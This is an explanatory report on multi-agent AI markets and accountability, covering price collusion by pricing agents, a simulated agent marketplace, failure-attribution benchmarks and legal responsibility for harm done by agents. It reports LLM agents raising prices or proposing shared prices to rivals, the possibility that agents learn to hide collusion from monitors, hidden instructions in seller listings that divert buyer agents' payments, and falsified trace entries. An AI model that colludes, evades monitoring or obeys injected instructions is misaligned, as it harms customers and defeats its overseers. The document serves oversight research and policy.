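Evidence also comes from a real market, although it predates language-model agents. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

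Agents sometimes collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that in a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents. Overseers who monitored the agents' messages would catch this. But if agents learned not to send such messages, they could still keep prices up by watching each other.

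### A marketplace run by agents

Most of these experiments use a formula for demand instead of real buyers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market for Microsoft in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. In the larger version, 100 customers and 300 businesses each have an agent, and the customers' agents look for a meal or a contractor. They can search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. An order succeeds only if it includes everything the customer asked for, such as a particular dish and live music.

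Some models came close to the best possible result for customers when the researchers gave the customers' agents the three businesses that fitted best, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. The customers' total benefit also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. When three businesses made offers, the fastest was usually 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen as the slowest. A business in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

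Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat by adding fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about rivals or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. These models are now old and the customers were simulated, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The experiment is more useful for showing what a customer could miss, since someone who received a suitable meal at an acceptable price would have no reason to suspect that a better offer had arrived a moment later.

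### What each party can see

Suppose a company's purchasing agent buys office chairs from another firm's sales agent. The sales agent has learned that this buyer accepts first offers, so it charges the buyer 8% more than it charges anyone else. The buyer's trace shows a polite exchange and a price within budget. The evidence of the higher price is in the seller's records of its other sales, which the buyer cannot see.

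| Information | Buyer's firm | Seller's firm | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, offers and payment for this sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The most the buyer would pay | Yes | No | Only if the buyer reveals it |
| The seller's costs and instructions | No | Yes | Only if the seller reveals them |
| Offers to other buyers | No | Its own | All those made on the platform |
| Sales elsewhere | Its own | Its own | No |

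In Magentic Marketplace, all searches, messages, offers and payments pass through a central system. The operator of such a platform could notice that one buyer always pays more, that the fastest seller nearly always wins, or that rivals' prices move together, much as the two purchasing agents' choices always matched in the earlier example. But without knowing the sellers' costs, the operator would struggle to tell collusion from a shared rise in costs. It may also have little reason to act if it takes a percentage of each sale.

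A platform can also make undercutting more attractive by steering customers toward cheaper sellers. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which platforms disrupted collusion this way. Like adding rivals, this raises the threshold for keeping prices high.

Regulators could obtain cost data and agent instructions that a platform can't see, but usually only from firms they already have reason to investigate. They could also test a firm's agent by running copies of it against each other and against different rivals. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that the test should use the whole system as the firm deploys it, including what market data it receives and how often it changes prices.

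Asking an agent whether it would collude does not replace other checks. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it said no, but in their experiment GPT-4 agents raised prices without being told to. A senior US Justice Department official warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", so owners may need better evidence than their agent's assurances.

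### Shared records and confidentiality

If firms pooled their agents' records, they could find many problems that none of them can see alone. But they would also reveal information that affects the prices they negotiate with each other. A buyer willing to pay $100 for something that costs the seller $60 to make would like to pay about $60. If the seller could read the records of the buyer's agent, it could ask for $100. The seller has the same reason to hide its costs.

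Firms may also have legal reasons for secrecy. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice not to disclose information about pricing tools publicly, because regulators or plaintiffs might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. Following this advice protects a firm but makes it harder for outsiders to check how its tool behaves.

Shared records can even help sellers collude. In another pilot from *Sticky Collusion*, five sellers' agents all asked the same price. After the researchers wiped the agents' memories and chat, the agents read the public record of past trades and went back to that price. Sellers in this market had nothing to gain by undercutting, so the pilot is weak evidence about ordinary markets, but it shows that resetting agents may achieve little if they can find the old price in a shared record.

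Keppo and colleagues connect their result on unequal information to the Justice Department's case against RealPage over pricing software that used competitors' private data. The settlement restricted the use of such data. Records kept to oversee agents should therefore go to someone who doesn't compete in the market.

Publishing the record late would help only a little. If rivals learn of an undercut from the record and respond k days after it begins, the undercutter earns 12 for k days, and the condition for keeping the high price becomes δ^k ≥ 3/7. With δ at 0.95, the value in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, undercutting would become profitable once the delay reached 17 days. With δ at 0.99, it would take 85 days. Rivals might also notice the undercut sooner because they were losing customers.

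A better compromise is for each firm to keep its own detailed traces while the platform monitors prices and offers. A regulator could then demand the rest in confidence. Hammond and colleagues also discuss ways for agents to reveal private information only on condition that the other side won't use it against them, though these methods remain mostly theoretical. Jurcys and Fenwick, writing about agents that negotiate copyright licenses, propose supervising agent markets as a whole through a combination of legal rules, technical standards and institutions that watch for failures.

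### Can competition do some of the oversight?

There is a good case that having different owners makes agents safer. A firm has little incentive to look for mistakes that favor it, but its rivals and customers have reason to look for them. If one seller's agent charges too much, another can take its customers, as the Q-learning agents did in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. A buyer whose agent compares several offers has some protection against a dishonest seller. Hugging Face, which had no interest in letting OpenAI's agents continue, shut them out and disclosed the breach before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents.

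When owners choose different models, their agents may not share the same faults. Competitors can also check each other without being assigned the job, whereas a company has to assign an internal reviewer.

Competition rewards whatever wins customers, which isn't always good behavior. In Magentic Marketplace, it rewarded speed and, with the weaker models, fake reviews. Competition over a shared resource can destroy that resource, as in the fishing simulations. Competitors also have no reason to expose a practice that benefits them all, such as charging high prices.

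Competition works best as a check on mistakes that outsiders can recognize. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until a copy of a biology textbook was listed at about $24 million. Any shopper could see that this price was wrong, but would have needed to know the sellers' costs to notice a price that was 15% too high.

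## Can one tell which agent caused a failure?

When two pricing programs priced a textbook at $24 million, the error was obvious, but the price didn't show which program to fix. Failure attribution means finding which agent caused a system to fail and at which step. In tests on teams of agents, the better methods usually identify the right agent but often miss the exact step. Some failures have no single cause, and experts who read the same trace often identify different mistakes.

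### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Several later studies adopted this definition.

Let τ be the trace of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i, t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. Then:

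Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

The decisive error is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1.

Suppose three agents, a planner, a researcher and a writer, produce a report on a company. The report must give the company's 2025 sales and include a table of its offices. The writer can't open the source documents. The finished report has the table, but the sales figure is wrong.

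| Step | Agent | Action | Result of correcting only this step | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the 2025 sales | No mistake to correct | 0 |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the 2024 annual report | Success | 1 |
| 3 | Researcher | Passes on the 2024 figure as the 2025 one | Success | 1 |
| 4 | Writer | Writes the report from what it received | No mistake to correct | 0 |

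Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have saved the report. Step 2 came first, so it is the decisive error and the researcher is the responsible agent.

This result depends on a judgment, made outside the formula, about whether the planner should have told the researcher which document to use. If it should have, step 1 was also a mistake. Correcting that step would also have produced a good report, so the decisive error would be the planner's.

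### Two mistakes at once

Now suppose the writer also leaves out the table. Correcting only the researcher's figure leaves the table missing, and correcting only the writer's omission leaves the figure wrong, so the report fails either way. Δ is therefore 0 at every step, and there is no decisive error, although two agents made mistakes.

This counterexample depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting the researcher would also restore the table, and that the first mistake in any trace would be decisive, however small. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. Their version makes it possible to distinguish important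 mistakes from trivial ones, but some failures then have no decisive error.

In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fill the gap by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. This needs a graded measure of failure, because neither correction alone changes the result of a pass-or-fail test. If an editor takes off five points for the wrong figure and three for the missing table, the researcher is held responsible, but an editor who cared more about the table would blame the writer for the same report.

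Another option is to divide the responsibility. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values from game theory, which average each step's contribution over every possible order of repairs. In the example, whichever repair comes second fixes the report, so each agent gets half the responsibility.

Shapley values also help in the opposite case, where either of two corrections would be enough. Measuring each correction separately would then count the same failure twice. In a test with two interacting steps, *Causal Agent Replay* found that the single-step effects added up to more than the true total.

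### Is a missed check worse than the original mistake?

Suppose a fact-checker reviews and approves the researcher's figure before the writer uses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the researcher's mistake is still decisive because it came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the fact-checker. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and they consider a mistake recoverable as long as an agent whose job is to catch it has yet to act.

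This only partly matches ordinary ideas of fault. People blame an auditor who signs off false accounts, but they don't usually excuse the accountant who wrote them. They also consider what each person could have known, so a researcher who relied on a mislabelled document seems less at fault than one who didn't read the date.

Chen and colleagues' rule can mislead an owner who uses it to decide which agent to replace. If the researcher makes ten mistakes and the fact-checker catches nine, the only failure counts against the fact-checker. The owner might then replace a fairly good checker and keep a careless researcher. Recording both the original mistake and the missed check would be more useful, though neither record would settle moral or legal responsibility.

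### How accurate are the methods?

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. The researchers then asked AI models to identify both from the traces. The models either read the whole trace at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest traces, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step was close to zero.

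Later methods do better. Liao and colleagues trace how an error spreads through a run, select up to four possible causes and ask a model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues made a second benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures. Its traces record what each agent received as well as what it produced.

| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
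| Who&When, best 2025 results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Liao and colleagues' method, hand-built system | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, the same method, automatically generated systems | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces and partial reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

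The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because they can label different answers as correct for the same trace. The method in the TraceElephant tests also had the correct answer to the task, while Liao and colleagues' method did not. Small differences in results mean little. On the 58 hand-built cases, Liao and colleagues' method found the step that caused the failure in two more cases than the previous best method.

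The gain from fuller traces is more convincing because it was measured on the same failures. If the writer leaves out the table, its output doesn't show whether it ignored the requirement or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs provided.

Most of these results come from GPT-4o, an old model, so they probably understate what current models can do. A newer paper, *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), compared a model trained specifically for attribution with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model. The specialized model identified the agent at fault in 81.0% of cases and the step in 63.3%, while DeepSeek did so in 54.3% and 32.7%.

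The traces in that test had automatic labels, which can make attribution look easier than it is. Researchers can easily produce many labelled failures by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run if it then fails. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 such failures. Expert-labelled sets are much smaller: *CatchBench* (2026) lists three, with 170, 200 and 204 failures.

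A planted error may look different from a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the Who&When Pro benchmark that help reveal the answer. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on planted errors and worse on natural ones. On a third, blaming every agent matched GPT-4.1's score on one common measure.

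An owner who acted on every verdict would repair the wrong agent about one time in three, given the accuracy reported in TraceElephant. Verdicts can be more reliable when totalled over many failures. In Who&When's hand-built system, all three original methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often, although they were often wrong about individual runs.

### When experts disagree

The human labels are uncertain too. In Zhang and colleagues' project, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Chen and colleagues measured how well their experts agreed before discussing the cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step.

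*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) kept experts' disagreements about what caused a failure instead of resolving them. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code.

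Many failures have several reasonable explanations, according to In and colleagues. Their figures may exaggerate the disagreement about the main cause, since experts could agree on the worst mistake and still differ about minor ones. But the results are a good reason to give developers a ranked list of possible causes instead of just one. Such lists matched the experts' rankings more closely when they combined answers from different companies' models than when they came from asking one model several times.

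### Testing a correction by running it

A more direct test is to go back to the suspected step, correct it and let the agents continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished trace cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

Rerunning is also difficult because, as Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Broke the System?*, one changed step can alter later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents. Their method has a model estimate the effect of a correction without running it.

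Even restoring the original state may not reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then had a scripted agent continue from a copy of each. With a 5% tool failure rate, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The copies left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies with one another or comparing final results would not have revealed the problem, because the copies all agreed and the final results never changed. No AI model took part, so the test doesn't show how much such differences affect real agents.

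### Is a single agent easier to diagnose?

With a single agent, the owner knows which agent failed but still has to find the step and the reason. TraceElephant includes 44 failures of a single coding agent and treats functions such as planning and tool use as separate possible sources of failure. With full traces, the method found the right step in 29.6% of these failures, about the same as for the two multi-agent systems (30.6% and 30.8%).

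Some failed runs contain no step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of a simulated customer service agent built on a small model. An action put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while it could still have succeeded. The proportion of failures with such an action ranged from 0% to 87.4% across the agents and tasks they examined.

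When an agent simply gives up, the benchmark's label by convention marks the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end of the run. As a result, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. A high score on such a test may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find causes.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels by scoring the repair itself. They gave 13 recent models 62 failed runs of single agents in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model chose one step and one replacement action. The software restored the earlier state, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. It also repeated the original action and continued five times, because an agent may recover by luck:

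score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In one run, most models replaced a faulty email to a customer. All five continuations succeeded with the best replacements, compared with one in five with the original email, so those replacements scored 80 points.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average, 51.3 points, but the differences among the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model, and two models chose the same step only 62% of the time. A successful repair doesn't prove that the model found the original cause, since a later action can undo an earlier mistake.

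Four of the models also supervised the same 62 runs live. Each could intervene once, just before an irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs but 30.6 as a live supervisor. The other three models' scores did not clearly differ between the two tasks. An owner choosing a model to monitor agents should therefore test it on runs in progress.

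### What the tests leave out

Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of $1,000. At noon, both see that nothing has been spent, and each places a $600 order. Cancelling either order would have kept them within the budget, so both orders are decisive, and neither came first. If one agent's order had gone through a millisecond earlier, that agent would count as the cause under the definition. It would be more useful to change the system, rather than either agent, so that agents must reserve money before they spend it.

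The benchmarks also provide traces that are in the right order and contain no deliberate falsehoods, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to work with missing timestamps and some falsified entries. Accuracy on TraceElephant fell sharply when the traces lacked just the agents' inputs and some background information. False entries could reduce accuracy more by implicating an agent that didn't cause the failure.

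The definition does not cover harm in a successful run. If a support agent answers a customer's question but also sends them another customer's record, the task has succeeded and Z is 0. An owner could redefine Z so that 1 means "harm occurred" and use the same formula, but someone would first have to notice the harm. Successful runs that cause no harm can also contain useful warnings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the checking failures in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy were also common in successful runs.

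Agents with different owners may define failure differently. When a sales agent overcharges a buyer for office chairs, the seller's agent has succeeded, while the buyer's has arguably failed. The buyer can't rerun the seller's agent to see whether another offer would have changed the result, and each firm has a reason to release only the records that suggest the other was at fault. A neutral investigator could test both agents together, but would need working copies of them and enough of both firms' records to recreate the sale.

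## Who answers for what the agents did?

Knowing which agent caused a failure doesn't settle who has to explain it, compensate the victims or stop it from happening again. An agent has no money and, as Chan and colleagues note in their paper on agent infrastructure, no legal identity, so a person or an organization has to answer for it. There are usually several candidates, and how the law divides liability among them affects how careful each will be. Existing rules work fairly well for one company's assistant but leave gaps when several companies' agents work in a chain.

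### Cause and responsibility

Suppose a letting company uses an agent to return tenants' deposits overnight. A fraudster emails new bank details in a tenant's name, and the agent sends the tenant's $4,000 to the fraudster. Five parties other than the fraudster could have prevented the loss.

| Party | Its part in the example | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that the agent runs on | Trained the model to be wary of changed bank details |
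| Maker of the agent | Built the agent's instructions and tools | Built in a check with the tenant |
| Operator of the orchestrator | Runs the service that assigns requests to agents | Sent unusual requests to a person |
| Deploying organization | The letting company | Required approval for new bank details |
| User | The employee who scheduled the nightly run | Read the list of pending payments |

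A party is a cause of the loss if the loss would not have happened without something it did or failed to do. All five may be causes in this sense without being equally responsible. Responsibility also depends on what each party knew, what it could do and what its job was. An employee who had no way to require approval is less responsible than a manager who could have required it and chose not to.

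One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind its dots, builds the dots and runs them. The names of the roles also vary. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for the company that operates an AI system and serves it to users. In the EU's AI Act, the deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which here means the letting company. A contract that makes "the deployer" liable should therefore define the word.

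### The problem of many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) is the classic account of responsibility for decisions with many contributors. Because so many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group. Thompson argues that both distort responsibility and that it is better to judge each official by what that official caused and chose.

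In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that a person in a large organization is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was one of its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This rules out many familiar excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse everyone who could have taken their place, and nobody would be responsible. The maker of the deposit agent therefore can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that the letting company would otherwise have bought an equally careless product.

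Executives can also be responsible for a mistake even if they did not foresee that exact mistake, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, anyone who sells payment software should know that fraudsters send false bank details.

Thompson accepts that, under this approach, the total blame can seem small beside the harm even after everyone has received their fair share. He proposes appointing people in advance to watch for faults in how the organization works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organization best often depend on it.

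The problem of many hands arises even with a single agent, since several firms may have built and run it. But the argument applies most strongly to groups of agents, where actions that each looked acceptable can combine to cause harm. Thompson's remedy also works better within one organization than across several. The letting company can appoint someone to oversee its own agents, but it can't give that person authority over the model developer.

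### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. People are responsible only for what they can control. If someone burns their house down with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, because they knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns while in use fits neither case, because its behavior depends on experience that neither its maker nor its operator chose.

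One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed. The operator had done nothing wrong either. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust. He doesn't think society will give up such machines, so he wants a way to deal with the gap in responsibility, in both morality and law.

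This argument applies most clearly to background agents. Matthias points out that an autonomous agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may not learn of a fault until it is too late to intervene. The user of a surface agent has a chance to object.

But a company that can't control a particular action can still control whether it uses the agent. If the letting company knows that its agent mishandles one payment in a thousand and runs it anyway, it can be held responsible for that choice. Matthias replies that a statistic doesn't guarantee against a particular error, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for that error. This is a good reason not to treat the company as if it had stolen the deposit, but it hardly justifies excusing the company from paying. Many legal systems make dog owners pay for bites they could not have predicted.

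Some philosophers reply that harm caused by AI leaves too many responsible people, not too few. The deposit example supports them, since all five parties could have done something. Companies also sometimes accept responsibility for actions that nobody ordered, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, people may be unable to explain their own part in what happened, the public may get no explanation from its institutions, and people may not feel obliged to prevent harm. The division is useful because money doesn't close any of the four. Even if an insurer repaid the tenant's $4,000, there might still be nobody who could explain why the agent treated the email as genuine.

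### The moral crumple zone

The opposite error is to blame a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that responsibility could fall on a human operator with limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography.

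One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, put the plane into a stall. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, so pilot error is only part of the explanation.

The user of a surface agent is in a similar position, because the record shows that they clicked "approve". When most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, this was stronger evidence of a problem with permission prompts than of a failing in any one tester. A company that relies on such prompts can predict that users will miss things, so it shares responsibility when they do.

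However, a person with limited control still has some control. Someone who receives a single clear request to send $4,000 to a new account, and approves it without reading it, deserves part of the blame. How much depends on what the request showed, how many others they had to answer that day and whether they could have stopped the payment.

The person in charge of background agents can also become a crumple zone. Suppose the letting company names an employee to oversee 500 nightly runs, but gives them no time to read the traces and no power to change the agent. The company has followed Thompson's advice in name only, and has mainly arranged for someone to take the blame.

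### Why shared liability can leave nobody paying

Moral responsibility concerns what has already happened, while liability also affects what companies do beforehand. Suppose any one of the four firms in the deposit example could add a check on changed bank details that costs 30 and prevents expected harm of 100. If the firms share liability equally, the check saves each of them 25. No firm will pay 30 on its own to save 25, even though the four together would gain 70. A firm liable for the whole harm would save 100 and would add the check.

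The four firms could split the cost, with each paying 7.5 to save 25. But each would do better still if the other three paid, and all four would have to agree, even though they may have no contract with one another.

More generally, a firm will pay for the check alone if its share of the liability is worth more than 30.

| Firm's liability | Saved by the check | Gain from paying for it alone |
|---|---|---|
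| 25% of the harm | 25 | −5 |
| 40% of the harm | 40 | +10 |
| All of the harm | 100 | +70 |
| All of the harm, but only a quarter of it leads to claims | 25 | −5 |

So the law has to give a large enough share of the liability to a firm that can take the precaution, but it doesn't have to make one firm liable for everything. The last row matters particularly for background agents. If victims never notice most of the harm, full liability may be no better than a quarter share.

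The example is a simple case of a result about teams from Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. As Rasmusen (1987) states it, no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can get them all to make the efficient effort. Let x be the team's output and sᵢ(x) the amount that member i receives. If extra effort raises output by 1, the member receives about sᵢ′(x), the slope of their share. To weigh effort against its full benefit, every member needs a slope of 1. But the shares must add up to the output:

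s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x

so s₁′(x) + s₂′(x) + … + sₙ′(x) = 1

If two or more firms divide each dollar of harm among themselves, they can't each bear the whole dollar.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider, so that the team's payments no longer have to equal the total harm. For example, each of the four firms could owe 100 whenever harm of 100 occurred, with 100 going to the victim and 300 to the state. Each would then have a full incentive to take its own precautions. But it would be hard to justify collecting four times the harm, and the firms would have a strong reason to hide failures.

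The result holds only if nobody can see who contributed what. If a trace shows which firm skipped a sensible precaution, a court can make that firm pay the whole amount. Good records therefore improve incentives and help investigators, but failure attribution is still too unreliable to decide such cases alone.

Making one party liable also has drawbacks. That party may be unable to fix the problem. The letting company couldn't retrain the model even if it bore all the liability, and a small customer has little power to make a large developer do so. The other parties have less reason to be careful. If the orchestrator's operator could prevent another 20 of harm for 5, it wouldn't do so unless somebody paid it to. And a liable firm with assets of only 20 can't lose more than 20, so it has no financial reason to spend 30 on the check.

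Powerful firms may also use contracts to pass liability on to others. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that American software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users.

A common compromise is joint and several liability. The victim can claim the full amount from any liable firm, and that firm can then recover part of it from the others. This means the tenant doesn't have to sue four companies. But if each firm still ends up paying 25, none has a new reason to add the check.

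### What the law asks now

The simplest case is one company with one assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's advice to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died. The airline's website chatbot had told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

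Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot only gave information, so it was not a full agent, but the same reasoning fits a surface agent that speaks for one company. Moffatt knew whom to sue and had a screenshot of the answer, while a tenant whose deposit disappeared overnight might have neither. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts.

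California has since ruled out a broader version of the airline's argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants therefore can't use Matthias's argument in this way in court. They can still raise other defenses, for example that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so the law doesn't determine how several defendants should share the cost.

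The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The main provisions are in two articles:

- Article 14 requires the provider, which supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely.
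- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system and suspend its use if serious risks appear.

These obligations were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that June. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into certain products that EU safety law covers. An agent that returns deposits probably won't be covered even then. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't be enough if other materials suggest such uses are feasible.

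Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly. Providers must design oversight measures, but deployers have only a weak duty to carry them out. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which can include those measures, so the Act could be read more strictly, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to setting up complex oversight. They also argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behavior as it happens and halt or reverse its actions. Stopping a background agent after it has paid a fraudster would not prevent the loss.

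Dividing the work among several companies causes further problems. An agent's provider needs detailed information about the underlying model, but the Act doesn't require the model's developer to supply all of it. Companies that make the tools agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories, so contracts have to set out their responsibilities. Victims can't sue under the Act, though they can sue under other laws. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a central body pool the information companies already report, since no single company can see the risks from a whole network of agents.

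One of those other laws is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, written to cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a victim claim full compensation from any one of several liable companies. It covers injury and property damage, but not a purely financial loss like the tenant's.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user. It also recommends giving each agent an identity, so that an organization can track it and establish who is accountable for it. The letting company could apply the framework by requiring human approval for every change of bank details. But the framework is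 not law, so a tenant could not sue the company simply for ignoring it.

Researchers, AI companies and government bodies that met in Singapore in May 2026 addressed chains of agents more directly. They recommended that whoever operates the orchestration layer keep oversight and records consistent when agents delegate work to subagents or across organizations, since that operator is best placed to see the chain. This works less well when a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, because each firm may run its own orchestrator. It doesn't work at all when agents organize themselves without an orchestrator, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

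### What an agent's identity can prove

Any of these rules is easier to apply if people can tell whose agent did what. An agent identifier is a label that distinguishes one running agent from others and can link it to further information. Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose an "agent card" that lists details such as the underlying system, the tools the agent can use and the parties involved. In their infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues describe "identity binding", which confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent, much as a license plate links a car to its registered keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when needed, for example in a legal case.

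Ordinary login tokens partly solve this, since they show a website which account an agent is using. But a token works for only one service. It can't link an agent's actions on two websites, or link a subagent to the agent that created it.

A record of delegation fills that last gap by showing who gave which powers to whom. For the deposit agent, it might contain three entries:

1. The employee authorizes the agent to return deposits of up to $5,000 each until Friday.
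2. The agent authorizes a subagent to return one tenant's deposit of $4,000.
3. The subagent asks the bank to make the payment.

If each party signs its entry cryptographically, the bank can check that nobody has altered the chain, that it leads back to the employee and that the payment is within every limit. The software should prevent an agent from passing on powers it doesn't have. The authorization also needs a cap on total spending, or the agent could exceed the intended amount by spreading many payments across subagents.

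| Question about the $4,000 payment | Can the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which agent's key signed the request? | Yes |
| Did the employee's authorization cover a payment of this size? | Yes |
| Had somebody stolen the key? | No |
| Had a false email misled the agent? | No; the trace might show this |
| Did the employee understand what they were authorizing? | No |
| Who should bear the loss? | No, though the record is useful evidence |

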